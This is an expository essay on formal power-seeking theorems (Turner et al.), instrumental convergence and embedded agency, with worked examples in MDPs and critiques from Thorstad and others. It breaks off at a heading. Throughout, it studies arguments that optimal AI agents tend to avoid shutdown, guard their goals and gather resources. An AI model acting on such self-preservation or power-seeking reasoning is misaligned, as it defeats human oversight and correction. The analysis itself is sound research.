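# Agent and environment in power-seeking theorems and in basin-of-attraction definitions of optimization

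## Two ways to describe a system that steers outcomes

Researchers use two different kinds of mathematical model to describe goal-directed behaviour. A Markov decision process (MDP) divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to them by fixed rules. A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a rule that takes each state to the next, and any agent in the system is just part of its state. Arguments about whether advanced AI would resist shutdown or gather resources draw on both. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem reached its published form in 2021. A well-known definition of optimization instead treats the optimizer and the thing it works on as one physical system that tends to end up in a small set of states.

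A robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley fits either description and is simple enough to specify in full.

### The robot and the ball as an MDP

Let the valley be a row of seven positions, numbered from −3 on the left slope to 3 on the right, with the bottom at 0. Long grass keeps the ball from rolling, so it moves only when the robot pushes it.

A *state* specifies the value of every variable in the model. The only variable here is the ball's position, so there are seven states. The *actions* are push left, push right and wait. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. If pushes always work, pushing left from 2 leads to 1 with probability 1. If one push in ten slips, it leads to 1 with probability 0.9 and leaves the ball at 2 with probability 0.1. The *reward* assigns a number to each state and defines the task. This robot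 gets 1 for every step on which the ball is at 0, and 0 otherwise.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the ball kept rolling after a hard push, its position would no longer be enough, and the modeller would have to add its velocity.

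A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies one adds up the reward each of them collects, counting later reward for less. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less, since a reward *t* steps away counts γ<sup>t</sup> times its face value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the size of this: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Murphy also reads the discount rate as a probability, as if each step carried a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends there. The *optimal value* of a state is the largest expected discounted total that any policy can achieve from it:

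$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

The optimal policy is to push the ball towards 0 and then wait. If γ = 0.9 and pushes always work, waiting at the bottom collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The optimal value is 9 one step from the bottom, 8.1 two steps away, and 7.29 at the rim. If one push in ten fails, the value one step away drops to about 8.9.

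A policy takes the state as its input, so the model assumes that the agent sees the whole present state, which is called *full observability*. Murphy starts from a more general model that has separate letters for the world's hidden state, the agent's observation, and the agent's internal state. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the world's state, and Murphy then uses the same letter for all three. This notation cannot represent a robot whose beliefs about the ball are wrong. If there were fog in the valley, the robot would face a *partially observable* MDP and would need some memory of earlier observations to choose well.

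The seven states also leave out the robot. Its program enters the model only as the policy, which the modeller is free to vary. The *agent boundary* is the line between what counts as agent and what counts as environment, and the two affect each other only through observations and actions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns to the environment everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, including the robot's motors, its sensors and even the calculation of its reward, although all of these are inside the robot's casing. This leaves the agent with little besides choosing actions. The boundary can also depend on the model's purpose. A driver's actions might be turns of the steering wheel, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go, and each choice yields a different decision problem.

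### The same valley as one dynamical system

The other description includes the robot in the state. The state *x* lists the ball's position, the robot's position and battery charge, and the contents of every memory cell, including those that hold the robot's program. The *update rule* *f* takes each state to the next, so the history of the valley starting from *x* is *x*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*f*(*x*)) and so on. This description has no separate step in which the robot chooses an action. When the robot pushes the ball, its camera, memory cells and motors are following the laws of physics, which *f* already covers.

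One way to describe such a system is by where it goes. An *attractor* is, roughly, a set of states towards which the system tends from many starting points, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points that lead there. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares this to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows towards the lowest point. John Milnor gives the exact definition in his lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion*. A state *x* belongs to the basin of a set *A* if, for every neighbourhood of *A*, however small, the sequence produced by applying the map *f* repeatedly to *x* eventually enters that neighbourhood and stays in it. For *A* to be an attracting set, Milnor also requires that *f* map *A* onto itself, that states starting close enough to *A* never stray far from it, and that some whole neighbourhood of *A* lie in the basin.

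One of Milnor's examples repeatedly applies the function *f*(*x*) = *x*²(3 − 2*x*) to a number between 0 and 1. Starting at 0.4, the sequence goes to 0.352, then about 0.284, and on down toward 0, while starting at 0.6 it goes to 0.648, then about 0.716, and up toward 1. Every number below one half is in the basin of 0, every number above it is in the basin of 1, and one half stays where it is. A *perturbation* is an outside change to the state while the system is running. If a perturbation moves the state from 0.3 to 0.45, the sequence still approaches 0, but if it moves the state to 0.55, the sequence approaches 1.

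The *target set* for the robot and its valley contains every state in which the ball lies at the bottom. It fixes one coordinate of *x* and leaves the rest open, so the robot may stand anywhere, with any amount of charge. The basin contains the states with a working robot, enough charge, an intact program and a ball within reach. If a passer-by carries the ball to the rim, the robot pushes it back. If the passer-by cuts the power cable, or flips the bit in memory that distinguishes left from right, the system leaves the basin. In this description, all three events are changes to *x*. The seven-state MDP covers the moved ball, but someone would have to add states for a cut cable or a flipped bit.

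*Attraction and Repulsion* also shows that if the update rule *f* changes by a small enough amount, a compact attracting set may shrink, but it cannot vanish or become much larger. This theorem does not apply to a small change in a robot's program, because the program is part of *x* and editing it leaves *f* unchanged.

A group of evolutionary biologists disliked the word "attractor" because to them it implied a mechanism with a purpose. Milnor replied in a footnote that the word only describes where typical orbits go. A ball in a smooth valley, for example, has a basin of attraction even though nothing steers it.

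### The instrumental convergence claim

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means, such as staying active or gaining resources, serve a wide range of final goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) contains the version that later work quotes. It identifies several instrumental values whose attainment would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many different goals and circumstances. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, but the values could be useful in this way without agents pursuing them. Turner and colleagues quote a version that ends with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

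Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. His second example is goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to advance its present goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom considers this more basic than self-preservation for software agents, which can make exact copies of themselves and need not prefer one copy to another. He allows that an agent might still change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of a goal that takes more storage than its likely importance justifies.

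The valley illustrates the self-preservation argument. Suppose the ball lies at 2 and a switch can turn the robot off for good. If the reward is for a ball at the bottom, staying on is worth 8.1, while being off is worth 0 because the ball never moves again. If the reward is for a ball at 2, the robot gets 10 either way. Of the seven goals of the form "ball at this position", six make staying on strictly better, and the other makes the two options equal.

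That count relies on the MDP description. The reward function is a separate part of an MDP, so changing it leaves the valley, the switch and the robot's abilities the same, and "a wide range of final goals" means a range of reward functions. The dynamical system has no reward function. The robot's goal is a pattern in some of its memory cells, so giving it another goal means starting from another state, which may differ in more than the goal. The update rule also doesn't guarantee that the robot takes the best action for its goal.

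Goal-content integrity, the claim that a robot will guard its goals against editing, cannot be expressed in the seven-state MDP unless someone adds the storage of goals to the state, because no action there can alter the reward function. In the dynamical system, *x* already includes the cells that store the goal, so one can ask directly whether the system returns to its old target after someone edits them.

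Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing such things as where its boundary lies and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. One can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20° with the goal of keeping the room at 20°. They cite earlier work by Nan Jiang to show that moving the boundary can change an agent's optimal policy. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. A sceptic could also reply that a new boundary picks out a new agent, a reading Abel and colleagues call natural. That reply is fair, but anyone applying a power-seeking theorem to a real robot still has to decide which part of the robot is the agent, because the theorem is about what is optimal for the agent.

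### Alexei and Emmy

An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it acts on, so the world can change it in ways other than through its observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only with the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, and can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom".

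Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, so her choice is part of that world rather than an input to a function outside it. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero, so calculating its expected result in the usual way, by conditioning on the action, requires dividing zero by zero.

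Alexei has a formal counterpart in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state the assumption that the agent's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment overwrites it, although the agent's actions can respond to what it perceives. The robot in the seven-state MDP is in the same position, except that it also knows which environment it is in.

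Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents, and the robot in a real valley has at least three of them.

1. They have no well-defined input and output channels. Rain can get into the robot's memory without passing through the camera.
2. They are smaller than their environment. The robot cannot store an exact model of a valley that has the robot in it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) works this out for an automaton simulated inside its environment, where the size of the automaton's internal state limits both its memory and its computation.
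3. They can reason about themselves and improve themselves. A simple ball-pusher does neither, but the systems that worry Bostrom would do both.
4. They consist of parts similar to those of the environment. The tool that mends the fence will also open the robot.

The four overlap. An agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, in which case its inputs and outputs can't be clearly defined.

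An obvious way to get from Alexei to Emmy is to use one probability distribution for both actions and observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does this with a single measure over the whole history, from which one can derive an agent part and an environment part. Wyeth and Hutter examined what happens to AIXI under such a change, using an environment whose signal to the agent just repeats its last action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the joint model's probability for the correct signals falls to zero, while AIXI's ordinary distribution keeps that probability above a fixed positive bound. This failure requires an adversary to pick the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever pick them itself. When they rescaled the joint model's predictions to add up to one, it learned to predict every computable deterministic environment.

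A guarantee about learning that holds for Alexei can fail once the model must also account for actions, and recovering part of it may require a specific repair. The power-seeking theorems are guarantees for agents like Alexei, who choose from outside the environment and see its whole state. Do they still hold when the agent is a few coordinates of a larger system, and we can identify only where that system tends to go?

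## How the 2021 power-seeking theorem works

In the valley with the off switch, staying on was strictly better for six of the seven goals and no worse for the seventh. Turner and colleagues do this kind of counting for all reward functions at once, in any environment with the right symmetry. Their "theorem" is a family of results. Some hold at every discount rate, while the shutdown result holds for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future.

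### Options as lists of visits

The setting is a *rewardless MDP*, an MDP with finitely many states and actions and no reward function. The paper's running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go up, left or right. Going up leads to shutdown (∅), which is a *terminal state*, meaning that every action there leads straight back to it. Going left leads to an entrance L₀ and then to a choice of two rooms, L₁ and L₂. Going right leads to an entrance R₀ and then to a choice of rooms R₁ and R₂. The agent can move between the two rooms on its side, but it can never return to the entrance or the start. The only difference between the sides is that the agent has to leave L₂ after one step, while it can stay in L₁, R₁ or R₂ for as long as it likes.

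A policy and a starting state together determine how often the agent visits each state. The *visit distribution* lists these visits, counting later ones for less:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here **e**<sub>*s*</sub> is a list with a 1 for state *s* and a 0 for every other state. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in L₁ forever makes 10 discounted visits to L₁. An agent that starts in L₁ and alternates with L₂ makes about 5.26 discounted visits to L₁ and 4.74 to L₂. The discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

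The value of a policy is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of its state. The optimal value of a state is the largest total that any visit distribution available from it gives. Turner and colleagues write *F*(*s*) for the set of visit distributions available from *s*, which formally represents the agent's options. *F*(∅) has one member. *F*(L₁) has two, staying and alternating. *F*(R₁) has three, because the agent can also move to R₂ and stay there.

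An option is *dominated* if no reward function makes it the single best choice. Alternating between R₁ and R₂ is dominated because it is never better than staying in whichever room has the higher reward. Alternating between L₁ and L₂ is not dominated, since it is the only way to collect the reward in L₂ repeatedly. The set *F*<sub>nd</sub>(*s*) contains the options from *s* that are not dominated.

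### POWER

Turner and colleagues take from philosophy the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can achieve one goal, so they average it over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions. They then make two corrections. They subtract the reward of the present state, which the agent receives whatever it does next. They also rescale the result, because total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1:

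$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in ∅ receives the same reward at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of ∅ is 1/2. An agent in R₁ can settle in the better of two rooms. The larger of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of R₁ is 2/3.

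For L₁, let *x* be the reward there and *y* the reward in L₂. After the two corrections, staying is worth *x* and alternating is worth (*y* + γ*x*)/(1 + γ). Alternating is better exactly when *y* is larger than *x*, so the better of the two is always worth (max(*x*, *y*) + γ*x*)/(1 + γ). Averaging over *x* and *y* replaces max(*x*, *y*) with 2/3 and the *x* in γ*x* with 1/2.

| State | Non-dominated options | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
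|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (shutdown) | stay | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| L₁ | stay; alternate with L₂ | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | about 0.588 |
| R₁ | stay; move to R₂ and stay | 2/3 | about 0.667 |

L₁ has less POWER than R₁ because an agent that prefers L₂ can occupy that state only every other step. An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER as the state the other leads to. With uniform rewards, L₀ has the same POWER as L₁, and R₀ has the same POWER as R₁. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than shutting down.

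A further result limits how much a reversible move can change POWER. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. When the distant future counts heavily (γ near 1), only moves that the agent cannot quickly undo can change its POWER much.

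An older measure, *empowerment*, is how much an agent's actions can influence its observations a fixed number of steps later. The modeller has to choose that number, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the result keeps alternating as the number switches between odd and even. POWER avoids this problem by using the discount rate instead.

POWER has a different weakness because it depends on the distribution 𝒟. If 𝒟 puts all its weight on a reward function that gives a reward of 1 in ∅ and 0 elsewhere, then ∅ has the greatest POWER a state can have. Anyone who says that shutdown "usually" leaves an agent with less power has to explain what "usually" means, since 𝒟 is open to choice.

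### A vote among shuffled reward functions

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches an apple, or the player reaches a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death by ghost gets the 10 in two of them, and reaching a fruit gets it in the other four. An agent that picks the ending with the highest utility therefore survives in four cases out of six, and any three different numbers would give the same count.

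The six assignments form an *orbit*. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function made by shuffling its rewards among the states. In the running example, which has eight states, the orbit has 40,320 members if every state has a different reward, and eight if one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, because one can shuffle the states in every reward function the distribution might produce.

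Turner and colleagues describe their definition of "most" as a vote among the members of an orbit. For two quantities *f*₁ and *f*₂ that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states, *f*₁(𝒟) ≥<sub>most</sub> *f*₂(𝒟) means that, in the orbit of every distribution 𝒟, at least as many members have *f*₁ > *f*₂ as have *f*₁ < *f*₂. Members with *f*₁ = *f*₂ aren't counted. A distribution can put all its weight on one reward function, so the definition also covers individual reward functions.

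This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one, because a tie is enough. For example, among the eight reward functions that give a reward of 1 in a single state, going left is better for the three that reward L₀, L₁ or L₂, and going right is better for the three that reward R₀, R₁ or R₂. The two directions are equally good for the remaining two. Despite this 3–3 tie, going right still counts as better for "most" reward functions as long as, in every other orbit, right is better for at least as many reward functions as left.

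### Why a copy decides the vote

Right never loses to left because of a symmetry. If we exchange L₁ with R₁ and L₂ with R₂, staying in L₁ becomes staying in R₁, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. Every option at L₁ becomes an option at R₁, and R₁ has one more, which is to move to R₂ and stay there. *F*(R₁) therefore *contains a copy* of *F*(L₁). The definition requires the relabelling to be an *involution*, meaning it swaps states in pairs or leaves them where they are, so doing it twice restores the original labels.

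Now suppose the reward is 1 in both L₁ and L₂ and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, the optimal value of L₁ is 10 and that of R₁ is 0. Exchanging the rewards in the same way as the states reverses these values. The proof shows that whenever the state with fewer options has the higher optimal value, such an exchange gives the state with more options the higher value.

Let *A* be the smaller set of options, *B* the larger one, and φ the involution, so that φ*A* is part of *B*. Write *v*<sub>𝒟</sub>(*A*) for the average value, under 𝒟, of the best option in *A*. Relabelling the options and the rewards together changes no values, so *v*<sub>𝒟</sub>(*A*) equals *v*<sub>φ𝒟</sub>(φ*A*). Adding options can only raise the best value, so this is at most *v*<sub>φ𝒟</sub>(*B*). Hence

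$$v_{\mathcal{D}}(A)\;\le\;v_{\phi\mathcal{D}}(B)\qquad\text{for every }\mathcal{D}.$$

Suppose that *A* is ahead under some 𝒟, so that *v*<sub>𝒟</sub>(*B*) < *v*<sub>𝒟</sub>(*A*). Using the inequality twice gives

$$v_{\phi\mathcal{D}}(A)\;\le\;v_{\mathcal{D}}(B)\;<\;v_{\mathcal{D}}(A)\;\le\;v_{\phi\mathcal{D}}(B).$$

The first step of the chain applies the inequality to φ𝒟 and uses the fact that applying φ twice gives back 𝒟. The two ends of the chain show that *B* is ahead under φ𝒟. Different distributions have different partners, so *B* is ahead under at least as many members of the orbit as *A* is.

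Proposition 6.6 applies this to POWER. If *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*<sub>nd</sub>(*s*′), then for every discount rate from 0 to 1, and for all distributions with bounded rewards,

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma).$$

In words, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. If *s* also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. So in at least one orbit, the reward distributions that give *s* more POWER than the other state outnumber those that give it less.

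Proposition 6.9 is about actions, and it has two conclusions. Suppose that the visit distributions open to an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* contain a copy of those open to it after action *a*′. If the agent cannot return to *s* after taking *a*′, then *a* tends to seek at least as much POWER:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_a\sim T(s,a)}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\right]\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{a'}\sim T(s,a')}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right]$$

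The other conclusion is about what an optimal agent does. Write ℙ<sub>𝒟</sub>(*s*, *a*, γ) for the probability that some optimal policy takes *a* in *s* when the reward function comes from 𝒟. If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond *a* and *a*′ only by taking one of these actions in *s*, or an action with the same effect, then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma).$$

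Both conclusions hold for right against left in the running example, and the extra option on the right makes the reverse statements false. For example, suppose the reward is 1 at L₂, 0.9 at R₂, and 0 everywhere else. At γ = 0.9, going right is worth 7.29 from the start, while going left is worth 4.26 because the agent keeps having to leave L₂. After the exchange, the reward is 1 at R₂ and 0.9 at L₂, and going right is again worth more, 8.1 compared with 3.84. These two reward functions are each other's partners, so no case where left is better offsets them. Going right is therefore better for strictly more of the reward functions in their orbit than going left is.

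The condition is hard to meet because a copy has to match step by step. Going up shuts the agent down, putting it in ∅ after one step and keeping it there. If the agent goes right, it spends a step in R₀ before reaching another state. Relabelling the states can't turn a path that stays in one state from the first step on into a path that visits R₀ and then another state, so proposition 6.9 does not cover the choice between going right and shutting down.

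Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents the environment as if it did. He uses a simplified version of the proposition to derive that going right tends to be optimal over shutdown at every discount rate. The 28 reward functions that give −1 in two of the eight states and 0 in the others are a counterexample. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, seven of them make shutdown optimal but not going right: the six that penalize R₀ but not ∅, and the one that penalizes both R₁ and R₂. Only six make going right optimal but not shutdown. The result that supports the claim about shutdown is the more demanding corollary 6.14, which Thorstad says he has left out.

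### Shutdown as a place to end up

As γ approaches 1, any finite stretch of time counts for less and less, so the step spent in R₀ stops mattering. Only the agent's *recurrent state distribution* still matters, which is the share of its time it spends in each state in the long run. RSD(*s*) is the set of these distributions that the agent can bring about from *s*. There are six from the start. The agent can end up staying forever in ∅, L₁, R₁ or R₂, or splitting its time equally between the two rooms on the left or the two on the right. A state where the agent can stay forever is a *1-cycle*, so this environment has four.

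Corollary 6.14 concerns *average-optimal* policies, which maximize long-run average reward. Let *x* be a 1-cycle that the agent can be sure of reaching from *s*, and suppose there is at least one other. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}\left(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\ \text{average}\right)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}\left(\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\ \text{average}\right).$$

For most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than *x* is at least as likely to be average-optimal as settling in *x* for good. If there is a third 1-cycle, the reverse statement is false. The proof swaps *x* with one of the other 1-cycles and then uses the pairing argument. The more general theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other. It requires that the remaining non-dominated outcomes share no states with either set.

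The corollary is not specific to shutdown. It also implies that average-optimal robots tend not to stay forever at the exact centre of a room, though they may well cross it. Shutdown is different only because it is a terminal state. An agent that enters ∅ never leaves, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid ∅ completely. If the operators always restarted the agent the next morning, being off would no longer be a terminal state, and the corollary would not imply that the agent tends to avoid it.

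Turner and Tadepalli prove that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit in this environment, because ∅ has three alternatives, L₁, R₁ and R₂. If ∅ is the only best place to end up under a reward function, swapping its reward with that of L₁, R₁ or R₂ makes it strictly better to stay on. The three swaps produce different reward functions, because each gives a different room the highest reward among the 1-cycles. Reversing a swap recovers the original function, so no two reward functions that favour shutdown produce the same result. Each therefore has at least three of its own counterparts that favour staying on. With *n* alternatives instead of three, the bound is *n*/(*n* + 1).

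We can check this with one of Thorstad's examples. The agent gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 in each left room, 1 in each right room and 0 elsewhere, so it prefers to shut down. There are 1,680 different ways to shuffle these rewards, and shutdown is the only average-optimal outcome in 321 of them, about 19 percent. In the valley from the previous section, the robot can wait with the ball at any of seven positions, and there is one off state. If each of these states can have its own reward, staying on is average-optimal for at least seven eighths of every orbit.

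Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but drop its score and allow any assignment of rewards to states. A ghost is about to catch the player on the left, so going left leads to a terminal "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the usual score. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal to die at once.

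The "game over" state includes the final position of everything on the screen, so dying somewhere else produces a different terminal state. If Pac-Man avoids this ghost, many of the outcomes he can still reach may be later deaths. He therefore tends to avoid dying immediately, which is weaker than a tendency to survive. The size of the majority also depends on how the modeller encodes the states.

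### What the proofs leave open

Optimal agents do not always tend to seek POWER, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. An agent can go north or northeast. The northern state gives access to three places where it could settle, and the northeastern state to only two of the same three. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has POWER 3/4 and the northeastern state 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going northeast with probability 2/3, because the best place to settle is usually one that the northeastern route also reaches, and going north would then be a detour. POWER is an average over reward functions, so occasional large gains from the third place raise it even though that place is not the best under most reward functions.

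The claim about resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the shutdown result that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They say they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for the conjecture. Drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

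The conjecture's claim about resources looks much easier to prove than its claim about harm to others. An agent with more fuel can often do everything it could do with less, and more. If a model represents fuel in its states, one could check whether the options with a full tank contain a copy of the options with an empty one. But a single-agent MDP represents other people only through the transition function, so it has no measure of what they lose. A proof of harm would need such a measure and would have to show that the agent's gain in options causes their loss.

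In his 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This goes further than the joint 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which notes that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Counting reward functions is also not enough to predict what an actual agent will want, because the count gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad bases his main objection on this point. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, but the fact that they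 can be swapped does not show that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of permutations that favor wrongdoing without making him any more dangerous.

The figure of three quarters can safely be read as a probability only under an assumption that makes the shuffles equally likely, such as independent and identically distributed rewards. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is average-optimal in the running example with probability about 0.235. A training process that reliably produced agents willing to be switched off would have a very different distribution, and the propositions would still hold for it. Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function from the safe part of an orbit, but that is a claim about designers and training, which the model does not include.

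Thorstad also shows that the same counting argument can favour a harmless outcome. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where every state is one step from every other. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either pair of rooms, so most reward functions favour going in and, in his example, counting sheep. Someone might object that a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number. The propositions still hold, because they allow each dream state to have its own reward, but the example weakens the inference from "most reward functions" to "most agents we might build".

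The results also rest on several assumptions, which Turner and colleagues state in their definitions or in their discussion of limits:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and rewards attach to states.
- The agent observes the whole state. Most real tasks are only partially observable.
- The agent follows an optimal policy. In complex environments even superhuman learned policies rarely do, although Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument to many other ways of making decisions.
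- One set of options contains an exact copy of another. Irregular randomness in the environment can spoil the match, and results for "almost similar" sets were left as future work.
- For the shutdown result, the agent maximizes average reward. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. The paper has no matching result for the probability that an action is optimal.

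Optimality also affects what POWER measures. One policy available to you is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues point out that it would be odd to say you therefore have the power to win. For such cases they define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, the agent can choose from an enormous number of actions, and two good outcomes each depend on finding a single one of them. An agent that knows everything gains POWER by moving to where it can reach those outcomes, but an agent that has not found the two actions gains more POWER, by the second measure, by going the other way.

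## What the decision process holds fixed

Two rules generate everything that happens in an MDP:

$$a_t=\pi(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim T(s_t,a_t)$$

The agent boundary lies between the policy π and the transition function *T*. The policy receives the state from the environment and returns an action, and nothing else crosses the boundary. *T* takes the action as input but not the policy that produced it, so the environment cannot respond to the policy itself or change it.

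An optimal agent in the rewardless MDPs of Turner and colleagues has several things fixed that can change for a real robot:

1. The transition function is the same at every step. If ice would make the robot's pushes slip more often, the modeller has to add states such as "ball at 2, ice on the ground" and specify in advance what happens in each.
2. The policy is not part of the state. Any function from states to actions is a policy, so seven positions and three actions give the valley robot 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 of them. Nothing that happens in the valley can take one away or swap one for another.
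3. The same actions exist in every state. A robot with a flat battery can still choose to push left, but the ball will stay where it is.
4. The agent has nothing to learn. An optimal policy is optimal for the actual transition function and reward function, as if the agent knew both.

The environment can therefore limit the agent only by restricting which states the agent can reach. Even in the terminal state that represents being shut down, the agent still has all its actions and picks one at every step, but its choices make no difference.

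Even a partially observable MDP has no set of possible internal states for the agent, so anyone who wants to model an agent whose internal state can change has to add one. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* adds such a set to a partially observable MDP and removes the reward function and the discount rate.

The fourth item matters when people ask an agent to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about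 disasters may now prefer to be off. In a fully observable MDP with a known reward function, a request can't be such evidence. It is one more feature of the state, and it affects the agent's choice only through the rewards and transitions.

A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad also examines, keeps the terminal state. After training, an agent meets a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further states that it never saw in training. For any reward function that makes shutdown optimal, swapping the terminal state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown no longer optimal, if the discount rate is close enough to 1. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, so each additional state that it can keep revisiting makes shutdown less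 likely. Thorstad disputes this assumption, arguing that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never met one. Even if he is wrong, the result still depends on modeling shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave.

### A chatbot with no computer

While revising the 2021 paper, Turner argued online with a commenter who writes as ofer about what happens if the model has no such state.

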